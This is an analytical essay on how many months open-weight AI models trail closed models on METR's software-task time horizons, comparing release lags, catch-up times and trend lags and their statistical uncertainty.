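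In each of these pairs, the open-weight model had roughly a third of the closed model's horizon. The ratio is 33% for gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, 34% for R1-0528 and o3 (which came out six weeks apart), and 36% for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These ratios are calculated from METR's horizons and the two secondary figures. Their similarity suggests a stable gap, but three pairs with such wide intervals can't establish one, and comparing against other closed models would have given different ratios.

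*How to game the METR plot* goes further and warns against drawing any conclusion about open versus closed progress from METR's results, because estimates for frontier models at the time depended heavily on just 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths. This matters less for the open-weight models, since METR had many tasks on both sides of a half-hour horizon. But the ratio also depends on the closed model's horizon, so the objection still partly applies.

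All eight open-weight horizons come from TH1, and METR's published comparison of TH1 and TH1.1 horizons includes no open-weight model. Mixing the two suites can distort the gap between open-weight and closed models. GPT-5's horizon is 2.4 times Kimi K2 Thinking's if both come from TH1, but 3.7 times if GPT-5's comes from TH1.1.

### Running a model that others host

METR can test a closed model through its developer's own service. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and some do it badly. A host might compress the weights to save memory, limit how much text the model can read at once, or mishandle the model's commands to its tools. An agent can then fail a task that the same weights would have completed on a better service.

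METR requires the provider to keep no data, which can rule out an otherwise suitable service. If the private tasks leaked into training data, later models could succeed by remembering the answers. The model's developer probably knows best how to run it, but also has the most use for new training tasks.

Speed also varies between services. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Artificial Analysis measured about 8 tokens per second on Moonshot's basic service and about 50 on a faster, more expensive one. Generating a million tokens during an attempt would take about 35 hours on the first service and less than six on the second. On a slow service, an agent could therefore reach METR's time limit on a task it would otherwise have finished. METR does not name the service it used for Kimi in its update log, and it is unclear how much the choice affected the result.

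Choosing a scaffold is difficult for any model, even with the developer's help. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own coding models, and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's default scaffold. METR did not run exactly the same tasks in both, but thought the results were reasonably comparable and suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working. Older models were also sensitive to such changes. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6.0 minutes with the new, and METR found the difference in the model's scores statistically significant.

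METR has less information about a model when it isn't working with the developer. It had access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, including an early version, and OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR's report on the DeepSeek and Qwen models mentions no such help.

The closed model also had a much larger token budget, 32 million per attempt. This advantage is smaller than it looks because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens for each action, and tokens beyond 5 million brought only modest gains.

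Open weights have a big advantage for measurement because nobody can withdraw them. Some closed models were no longer available to test by the time METR moved to TH1.1. An evaluator with enough hardware can run a downloaded model on its own machines years later, which also keeps the tasks private. The hardware is a serious obstacle for a model with a trillion parameters, but METR or another group could still fill the gaps in the open-weight record.

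### The gap in coverage

Those gaps have grown. As of August 2026, METR's log contained no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking. In the same period, METR added eight closed models, from Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR also lists three recent models that it has not measured, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all of which are closed.

Meanwhile, open-weight developers released one flagship model after another. DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, MiMo 2.5 and Google's Gemma 4 all appear in a single monthly roundup by Brand and Lambert (2026), *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have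 Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Opinions differ on whether these models are catching up. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks." A few months earlier, CAISI had evaluated DeepSeek V4 and, according to Brand and Lambert's summary, found that open models were falling further behind the American frontier. METR's log has no time horizon for V4 or K3, which would help settle the question for long software tasks.

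METR's November 2026 update may not have changed this. Kinniment and colleagues describe it as covering public models relevant to speeding up AI research and development, which could include open-weight ones. Press accounts mention only closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 in Newsroom America and GPT-6 Astra in Faisal's article. No open-weight model has a confirmed TH2 horizon, so the latest horizon available for comparison is Kimi K2 Thinking's, which is a year old and comes from a suite METR has since replaced twice.

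METR warns readers not to treat its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. One evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, although it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

METR focuses mainly on the most capable models. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. METR planned to work with AI companies on these assessments, using information from the companies and evaluations of their most advanced models. When it introduced TH1.1 two months later, METR was also prioritizing tests that could measure very strong models.

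Skipping open-weight models is reasonable for that purpose, because if the most capable models cannot yet escape human control, a model that trails them by some months is unlikely to. This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse, where missing safeguards matter as much as capability, so METR's choices leave out models that matter to anyone planning defenses. A missing time horizon is also not evidence that an open-weight model is far behind, since METR has skipped strong closed models too.

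### Predicted horizons

One way to estimate a horizon that hasn't been measured is to predict it from other benchmarks. A line fitted to models with both a measured horizon and a combined capability score relates the logarithm of the horizon to the score. That line then gives an estimated horizon for a model that has only a score.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, o3 scores 147.27 and GPT-5 scores 150.00, and their TH1 horizons are 94 and 138 minutes. The horizon therefore grows by 0.55 doublings over 2.73 points, or about 0.2 doublings per point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 139.63, which is 7.64 points below o3. At the same rate, that gap corresponds to 1.55 doublings, so the predicted horizon for gpt-oss-120b is about 32 minutes.

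The secondary figure for gpt-oss-120b's measured horizon is 45 minutes, about half a doubling above the prediction. That is fairly close for a line drawn through only two models, when a proper regression would use many more. But the model's score could be anywhere from 134.51 to 142.67, and that uncertainty alone allows predictions from 16 to 49 minutes. A prediction like this can roughly indicate how long a task an untested model might manage, or help METR decide which model to test next.

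Such predictions aren't independent evidence of how far behind an open-weight model is. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores almost the same as two closed models, GPT-5 nano (139.77) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (139.67). The line predicts nearly identical horizons for all three because it uses only the score. If gpt-oss-120b were much worse at long tasks than the other two, the prediction would not show it.

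The same is true of any formula in which a higher score always means a longer predicted horizon. Such a formula keeps the models in the same order, so it gives the same lag as the scores do. Stating the result in hours of human work adds no information about long tasks.

Comparing an open-weight model's predicted horizon with a closed model's measured one is weak evidence of the gap between them. METR has measured mostly closed models, so closed models largely determine the line used to predict horizons from benchmark scores. Applying that line to an open-weight model assumes that it has the same horizon as a closed model with the same score, which is the assumption that needs testing. If open-weight developers had improved benchmark scores at the expense of long tasks, the predicted horizons would be too long and the predicted gap too small, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the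 error.

Including benchmarks that require an agent to use tools over many steps makes the prediction more relevant. Those benchmarks then provide the evidence about long tasks, and their scores can be compared directly without being converted into horizons.

A better use of the line would be to test the assumption behind it, by fitting it to closed models alone and checking whether open-weight models' measured horizons fall consistently below it. The eight open-weight models measured so far have horizons of at most about an hour, while the predicted horizons of most interest now, for models like DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, would probably be much longer. Even one or two direct measurements of such models would be more useful than a larger set of predictions.

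## Turning time horizons into months

DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the longest horizon of any open-weight model in METR's June 2025 data, at 31.2 minutes. OpenAI's closed o3 had a horizon of 92.2 minutes. There are three main ways to turn figures like these into months. The release lag is the time from an open-weight model back to the first closed model with a horizon at least as long. The catch-up time is the time from a closed model forward to the first open-weight model with a horizon at least as long. The trend lag is the number of doublings between two horizons, multiplied by the frontier's doubling time.

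The three methods would give the same answer if open-weight and closed models improved smoothly and at the same rate. They differ because developers release models at irregular intervals, the pace of progress changes, and METR has measured only some of the models. For R1-0528, the answers range from under six months to almost eleven.

The lags below are calculations from METR's TH1 horizons and release dates, not figures that METR published. A month here is one-twelfth of a 365-day year.

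### Release lag

The release lag is the time from the release of the first closed model with at least the same horizon as an open-weight model to the release of the open-weight model itself. R1-0528 has a horizon of 31.2 minutes. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, falls just short at 29.0 minutes. The first closed model to reach 31.2 minutes was OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024, with a horizon of 39.2 minutes. DeepSeek released R1-0528 174 days later, on May 28, 2025, so the release lag is 5.7 months.

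The same procedure gives these lags for all six open-weight models in METR's June 2025 data:

| Open-weight model | Release date | 50% horizon | First closed model at least as high | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | 2.2 minutes | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 14, 2023) | 14.8 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | 5.2 minutes | GPT-4 (5.4 minutes, March 14, 2023) | 18.2 months |
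| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 18.5 minutes | o1-preview (22.1 minutes, September 12, 2024) | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 26.9 minutes | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.0 minutes, October 22, 2024) | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 24, 2025 | 23.1 minutes | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.0 minutes, October 22, 2024) | 5.0 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 31.2 minutes | o1 (39.2 minutes, December 5, 2024) | 5.7 months |

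The result can depend heavily on the matching rule. V3's horizon is 18.5 minutes, only about 15 seconds longer than the 18.2 minutes of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on June 20, 2024. The difference is negligible, but because Claude's horizon is shorter, the rule matches V3 to o1-preview, which came out almost three months later. If V3 is instead matched to the closed model with the next-shorter horizon, its lag rises from 3.5 months to 6.2.

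A small difference in horizon can also lengthen the lag. Qwen2.5-72B's horizon is about 12 seconds shorter than GPT-4's. If it had been slightly longer than GPT-4's, the first closed model to match or exceed it would have been the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the lag would have been 10.5 months instead of 18.2. The closed frontier rises in steps, sometimes many months apart, so a change of a few seconds in an open-weight model's horizon can change its release lag by the full time between two steps.

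Matching an open-weight model to the first closed model above it gives the shorter lag, so this rule is more generous to open-weight models. It is also easier to defend, because it refers to a closed model that people could use and that was at least as capable. Matching to the closed model below shows only that the open-weight model has overtaken it. For V3, though, reporting both figures would be more informative than choosing one.

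Release lags can come out too short because METR has not tested every closed model. For example, if an untested closed model released in November 2024 had a horizon of 35 minutes, that model would replace o1 as R1-0528's first match, and R1-0528's lag would be longer. Adding closed models to the data can lengthen a release lag but never shorten it.

The release lag also doesn't reflect how far the frontier has moved since the matched closed model came out. By the time R1-0528 came out, OpenAI had already released o3, which had three times R1-0528's horizon. If o3's horizon had been ten hours, R1-0528's release lag would still have been 5.7 months.

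### Catch-up time

The catch-up time is how long defenders had between a closed model's release and the release of the first downloadable equivalent. For the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the count starts on October 22, 2024. DeepSeek-R1, released the following January, fell two minutes short of Sonnet's 29.0-minute time horizon. R1-0528 was the first open-weight model in METR's data to pass it, so the catch-up time is 7.2 months.

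The table shows catch-up times for GPT-4 and for closed models released from June 2024 to April 2025. The horizons for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking are the rounded, second-hand figures.

| Closed model | Release date | 50% horizon | First measured open-weight model at least as high | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 5.4 minutes | DeepSeek-V3 (December 26, 2024) | 21.5 months |
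| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | June 20, 2024 | 18.2 minutes | DeepSeek-V3 (December 26, 2024) | 6.2 months |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 22.1 minutes | DeepSeek-R1 (January 20, 2025) | 4.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 22, 2024 | 29.0 minutes | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 28, 2025) | 7.2 months |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | 39.2 minutes | gpt-oss-120b (about 45 minutes, August 5, 2025) | 8.0 months |
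| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 54.2 minutes | Kimi K2 Thinking (about 58 minutes, November 6, 2025) | 8.4 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 92.2 minutes | None | Unknown |

The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is sensitive to which estimate of the model's horizon is used. In its original study, METR estimated that horizon at 59 minutes, and Kimi K2 Thinking fell just short of that.

Gaps in METR's coverage of open-weight models can make the catch-up time too long and the release lag too short. GPT-4's catch-up time of 21.5 months is almost certainly too long for this reason. METR has published no horizon for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts that model only 71 days behind the closed frontier on a combined score, so it could well have matched GPT-4's five-minute horizon several months before V3 did.

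The lag can differ depending on the rule. V3 was the first measured open-weight model to match the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude's catch-up time is 6.2 months. V3's release lag is 3.5 months, because that rule pairs it with o1-preview. Both figures are correct, so "the lag" is ambiguous unless the rule is stated.

### Models without a match

No open-weight model in METR's data has matched o3's time horizon of 92 minutes. The last one METR measured, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a far shorter horizon, and Moonshot released it 204 days after o3 came out. The catch-up time for o3 is therefore longer than 6.7 months, unless an open-weight model that METR didn't measure had already matched it.

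An open-weight model has very probably passed 92 minutes since then, but the date is unknown because METR's log has no time horizons for likely candidates such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.

Statisticians call an observation like this one censored, meaning they know the minimum duration but not the actual one. The usual example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive. If the researchers dropped those patients and averaged the survival times of the others, the disease would look deadlier than it is, because the dropped patients are the ones who lived longest.

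Dropping unmatched closed models has the same effect. The five completed catch-up times from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet average 6.8 months. If o3's catch-up time turned out to be 12 months, the average would rise to 7.7. The problem is worst for the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, 91 days before Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 could therefore have entered the average only if an open-weight model had matched it within three months, so an ordinary catch-up time of six months could not have appeared in the data.

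Medical researchers keep unfinished cases and record each as lasting at least as long as they observed it. Survival analysis can then combine these with the completed cases. Seven or eight closed models are too few to give a precise average this way, but listing o3 as "more than 6.7 months" is still better than leaving it out.

*How far behind are open models?* avoids the problem in a different way. It sets a series of thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, including METR's time horizons, and measures the catch-up time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. But it assigns each catch-up time to the open-weight model's release date. All the gaps that closed on a given date are then known, and any still open can only be assigned to later dates. Gaps that closed in January 2025, for example, can therefore be compared fairly with those that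 closed a year later.

The approach can produce larger numbers than the release lag, which was 3.5 months for V3. V3 raised the longest measured open-weight horizon from 5.2 minutes to 18.5 minutes. With a threshold at 6 minutes, the lag would have been 13.7 months, counted from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. With a threshold at 10 minutes, it would have been 6.2 months, counted from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

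A reader of the analysis objected to one such case. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, one data point showed a gap of about ten months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although closed models with comparable scores had come out less than ten months before it. One of the analysts replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind but had closed a gap that had lasted about ten months.

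The clock method has two weaknesses. The measured gap changes only when an open-weight model crosses a new threshold, so if open-weight models stopped improving, it would stay at its last value while the real gap grew. The analysts also point out that the first model to cross a threshold tends to have had a lucky score. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky early crossing and may make the gap look too long.

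Incomplete testing is another difficulty, and handling it took judgment. The analysts discarded a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the gap significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions, and the analysts overruled some of them, each time to include data it had rejected.

### Trend lag

The trend lag needs no matching model, so it works for o3. The formula is:

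**trend lag = doubling time × log2(closed model's horizon / open-weight model's horizon)**

o3's horizon is 2.96 times R1-0528's, which is 1.564 doublings. At the original study's doubling time of about seven months, the trend lag is 1.564 × 7, or 10.9 months. At four months, it is 6.3 months.

A faster frontier shrinks the trend lag because each doubling then represents less time. It can also increase the ratio between closed and open-weight horizons, even if open-weight models aren't taking longer to follow. For example, if open-weight models always follow exactly six months behind, closed models will have 1.8 times their horizon when the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, and 2.8 times when it doubles every four months.

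For R1-0528 and o3, a doubling time of seven months is too long. o1 and o3 came out 132 days apart, and the frontier's horizon rose from 39.2 to 92.2 minutes between them, doubling about every 107 days. Two models are not enough to establish a rate, but this one is close to the 109 days that METR found on TH1 for models released since 2024. At 109 days per doubling, the trend lag is 5.6 months. METR's slower TH1 rates, for models released since 2023 and since 2019, give 8.5 and 10.1 months. The rate since 2024 is the best choice here because the closed frontier's horizon rose from 31 to 92 minutes during that period.

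Later comparisons may need another rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the TH1.1 update, estimates that horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The doubling time of about 3.6 months reported for TH2 suggests that growth had not slowed by November 2026. If it does slow as predicted, an open-weight model with a third of the frontier's horizon will be 11.1 months behind instead of 5.5.

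The trend lag estimates how long the closed frontier takes to advance from one horizon to another. Open-weight developers would take the same time only if they improved equally fast over that range, so the lag does not forecast when open-weight models will catch up.

The formula also ignores the models' release dates. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out 42 days after OpenAI's o3, and the frontier's trend presumably kept rising in between. Measured from the trend on the day R1-0528 came out, the lag is therefore 1.4 months longer, or 7.0 months at the 109-day rate. Models released at almost the same time, such as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, don't need this adjustment. Their trend lag is 11.3 months at a seven-month doubling time and 6.5 months at a four-month doubling time, while gpt-oss-120b's release lag, counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 5.3 months.

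The choice of success rate can matter as much as the choice of doubling time. At 80% success, o3's horizon is 5.4 times R1-0528's, and the trend lag is 17.1 months with a seven-month doubling time or 9.8 months with a four-month one. R1-0528's release lag also grows, from 5.7 months at 50% success to 8.5 months at 80%, because o1-preview was the first closed model to match its 80% horizon. The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures, since R1-0528's 80% horizon may be low only because of how METR fits the curve.

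Mixing suites also distorts the trend lag. o3's TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes is 1.96 doublings above R1-0528's TH1 horizon. At seven months per doubling, the lag is 13.7 months, almost three months more than when both horizons come from TH1.

The trend lag also treats every doubling of the horizon as equal progress. This is doubtful between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. V3, with a horizon of 18.5 minutes, came out three weeks after o1, whose horizon was 2.1 times as long. At a seven-month doubling time, that ratio gives V3 a trend lag of 7.6 months. About two-thirds of the lag comes from the stretch between 18.5 and 30 minutes, where a doubling may take very little improvement.

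Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler found that they changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move a 10.9-month lag by about one month at most.

### Which dates to count from

All three methods depend on release dates, and it isn't always obvious which date to use, because a developer may offer an open-weight model through its own service before publishing the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. In the meantime, K3 was in practice a closed model.

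Raschka measures the lag to the day the weights become public, which gives 95 days for K3. July 27 is 95 days after April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so Moonshot probably released the weights on schedule. Measuring to the unveiling instead would make the lag ten days shorter. The weights' release date is the right one for questions about misuse, because the developer controls the model until then. The unveiling date is better for judging how quickly a laboratory can build a model of a given ability.

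The lag also grows after release. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind on Raschka's measure. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but Raschka put it 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

METR's data shows the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was 3.0 months behind the closed frontier when it was released in January 2025. No open-weight model that METR measured beat its horizon until R1-0528 came out on May 28. The lag had grown to 7.1 months by the day before that release, which cut it to 5.7 months. Release lags record only the low points of this cycle, so their average understates how far behind the best downloadable model is on a typical day.

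METR sometimes adds a model to its chart long after the model's release, so lag has to be calculated from the release date. METR added the Qwen models on June 27, 2025, more than a year after Alibaba released Qwen2-72B. Using the June 2025 date would have nearly doubled that model's calculated lag.

Laboratories have closed models before the public can use them, which makes it harder to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best model in any laboratory. METR (2026) published its summary of a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations date from September 23, before Anthropic deployed the model. So Anthropic had an early version at least 47 days before the summary appeared. Outsiders seldom learn even this much about when a laboratory first had a model.

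Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before release, so only the difference between the two delays matters. If a closed laboratory held a model back for three months and an open-weight developer released a matching one after a month, the release lag would understate the development lag by two months. These delays also change over time. If closed laboratories began to hold their best models back for longer, open-weight models would appear to be catching up even if their developers were building equivalent models no sooner than before.

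## How uncertain the lag is

DeepSeek's R1-0528 has a release lag of 5.7 months if its time horizon is 31.2 minutes. But METR's 95% interval for that horizon runs from 13.0 to 63.9 minutes, and the lag changes a lot across that range. Unless credited to a source, the lags, ranges and probabilities below are calculations from METR's horizons, intervals and release dates.

### From minutes to months

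The table shows which closed model R1-0528 would match at each point in its interval, holding the closed models' horizons at METR's central estimates.

| R1-0528's horizon | First closed model at least as high | Release lag |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0 to 18.2 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original (June 20, 2024) | 11.2 months |
| 18.2 to 22.1 minutes | o1-preview (September 12, 2024) | 8.5 months |
| 22.1 to 29.0 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new (October 22, 2024) | 7.2 months |
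| 29.0 to 39.2 minutes | o1 (December 5, 2024) | 5.7 months |
| 39.2 to 54.2 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 24, 2025) | 3.1 months |
| 54.2 to 63.9 minutes | o3 (April 16, 2025) | 1.4 months |

The interval therefore allows any of six lags, from 1.4 to 11.2 months. The middle rows are more likely than the outer ones. If the error follows a bell curve on a scale of doublings, the lag has about a 72% chance of being 3.1, 5.7 or 7.2 months, and about a 29% chance of being 5.7 months.

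R1-0528's trend lag behind o3 is just as uncertain. With a doubling time of 109 days, the lag is 5.6 months, but it ranges from 1.9 to 10.1 months across the interval for R1-0528's horizon alone. o3's horizon also has an interval, from 46 to 169 minutes. When both horizons vary across their intervals, R1-0528 could be anywhere from 13.3 months behind o3 to 1.7 months ahead of it.

That last range is far too wide. It assumes that METR has greatly overestimated one horizon and greatly underestimated the other, but many of the errors should push both horizons in the same direction.

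### Errors that both models share

Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR (2026), considers the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by resampling the tasks separately for each model. The resulting interval shows how much one model's horizon might change with other tasks, but not how much the gap between two models might change.

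Suppose the suite's tasks happened to be too hard, and a fairer sample would raise every model's horizon by half. R1-0528's horizon would rise to about 47 minutes and o1's to about 59 minutes, so o1 would still be the first closed model above R1-0528 and the lag would stay at 5.7 months. In the table above, a 47-minute horizon matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gives a lag of 3.1 months, but only because the closed models' horizons are left unchanged.

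A paired bootstrap would take this into account. Each repetition would draw one random set of task families, and of tasks within them, and use it for R1-0528 and all the closed models. It would draw the attempts at each task separately for each model, since each model's runs are its own. It would then fit every model's curve, find the first closed model to match R1-0528 and record the lag. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded lags would give an interval for the lag. METR has published data for both TH1 and TH1.1, so an outside analyst could attempt this.

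How much narrower the interval would be depends on how strongly the two horizons' errors are correlated. For the trend lag, a rough calculation can stand in for the bootstrap, by treating both errors as bell curves on the scale of doublings:

| Correlation between the errors | 95% range for R1-0528's trend lag behind o3 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.3 to 10.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1.8 to 9.4 months |
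| 0.8 | 3.1 to 8.1 months |

Thomas Kwa writes in a note for METR on the measure's limitations that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated. His wording suggests a moderate correlation, which would make the range for the lag several months wide.

A paired test, which compares scores task by task, can detect a difference between two results even when their intervals overlap. When METR ran o3 on the same tasks in its old and new testing software, the horizons were 94 and 78 minutes, with intervals of 49 to 171 and 39 to 150. The intervals alone don't distinguish the two results, but a paired test found a statistically significant difference. That was one model tested twice, though, and two models from different developers will share less of their error.

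Barry recalculated horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Most of that drop came from losing its high scores on a few machine learning research problems. A change of tasks can therefore barely affect one model's horizon but greatly change another's, and a paired bootstrap would rightly count this as uncertainty about the gap.

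Errors in the human times mostly cancel, but uncertainty in the doubling time also makes a trend lag uncertain. METR's TH1 estimate of the doubling time is 165 days for models released since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211. Even if both horizons were exact, that interval would put R1-0528 between 6.6 and 10.9 months behind o3. METR gives no interval for the faster rate since 2024, which is based on fewer models.

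### 50% and 80% success

At 80% success, R1-0528 drops from first to last among the four DeepSeek models, and its release lag grows by almost three months. The other models' lags don't all grow with it:

| Open-weight model | Release lag at 50% | Release lag at 80% | First closed match at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 14.8 months | 14.8 months | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 months | 18.2 months | GPT-4 |
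| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months | o1-preview |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 months | 4.3 months | o1-preview |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.0 months | 3.6 months | o1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 months | 8.5 months | o1-preview |

The average lag of the four DeepSeek models rises only from 4.3 to 5.0 months, and V3-0324 moves closer to the frontier. If open-weight models were generally less dependable than closed ones of similar ability, their lags should grow more consistently.

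R1-0528's 80% horizon is also very uncertain. METR's interval runs from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes, which corresponds to lags of 18.7 to 3.1 months.

The 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% horizon. METR fits each model's results with a curve defined by two numbers, the horizon and the slope, so the curve can't fit the tasks a model usually passes separately from those it usually fails. As Kwa explains, a model that improves at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the whole curve.

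Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which could only improve its record. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the curve. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because it was so close to the limit of the suite.

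R1-0528's curve is unusually flat. A few careless failures on short tasks or a few lucky successes on long ones could have caused this. The June 2025 figures also predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that flattened every curve slightly and lowered 80% horizons across all models.

If all models share a slope, the release lags are the same at both success rates. Barry found that the version with a shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than the others he tried, which suggests that much of the difference between R1-0528's two lags is noise. It can't prove this, because it assumes that models don't differ in dependability. Still, the evidence for the 5.7-month lag is stronger than the evidence for the 8.5-month lag.

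### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

METR also assumes that its curve has the right shape when it calculates its intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. They tried two alternatives to METR's straight line.

The first keeps a shared slope but replaces the line with a spline, a smooth curve built from several joined pieces.

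The second adds item response theory. It estimates each task's difficulty from how all the models performed on it. Human time and task family help predict that difficulty but don't determine it, so a 20-minute task can be harder than most two-hour ones. The method also allows for similarity between one model's repeated runs on the same task.

Nguyen and Fithian compared these with the straight line by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from fits to the other four. Both alternatives scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of the predictions, although most of the differences for individual models were too small to be conclusive.

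Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are the most affected by the flat stretch. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models.

The flat stretch casts doubt on trend lags that start inside it, such as the one between DeepSeek-V3 and o1. More reassuringly, Nguyen and Fithian's item response model also gives each AI model an ability score, based on its results on every task. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons for frontier models, accounting for 99.6% of the variation in the horizons' logarithms. METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so METR's figures behave more like an ability scale than like true horizons. On that scale, each doubling represents roughly the same gain in ability.

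V3's trend lag may therefore be more reliable than the flat stretch suggests, even if 18.5 minutes poorly describes the tasks V3 can do. The comparison used frontier models and TH1.1, so applying it to DeepSeek and Qwen models measured on TH1 is an inference.

Stretching or compressing parts of the time scale doesn't affect release lags, because the models stay in the same order. Release lags are uncertain here because too many models have similar horizons. V3, V3-0324, R1 and o1-preview all fall between the original and new versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have horizons of 18.2 and 29.0 minutes. That range spans only two-thirds of a doubling, less than the typical error on either side of a single horizon estimate.

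If the suite can't reliably rank models within that range, each DeepSeek model in it could match any of the three closed ones, which were released over a span of four months. V3's lag could then be from 2.1 to 6.2 months, R1's from 3.0 to 7.0, and V3-0324's from 5.0 to 9.1. R1-0528 is above the range, but its time horizon is only two minutes longer than the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so its lag could easily be 7.2 months instead of 5.7.

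The Qwen lags are even less certain. Qwen2.5-72B's measured lag is 18.2 months because its horizon was 12 seconds shorter than GPT-4's. On TH1, OpenAI's next version of GPT-4, from November 2023, had a much longer horizon than the original, at 8.5 minutes against 5.4. On TH1.1 the two were nearly equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. If they are equal and Qwen2.5-72B is slightly better than both, its lag would be measured from Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and would be 6.5 months. The available data aren't enough to tell whether Qwen2.5-72B was half a year behind or a year and a half.

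### Few long tasks, and training towards them

TH1 has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the closed frontier advanced during 2025. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that only six of these took longer than two hours and that most of the six were cybersecurity contests, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen a horizon considerably.

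This problem affects the lag mainly through the closed models' horizons. R1-0528's release lag depends on o1 and its neighbors, whose horizons are below an hour, but a trend lag measured from the newest closed model depends on the long tasks that are scarce. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide. At TH1.1's rate since 2024 of one doubling every 89 days, that is 10.6 months of uncertainty in any open-weight model's lag behind Opus 4.6, before counting the error in the open-weight model's own horizon.

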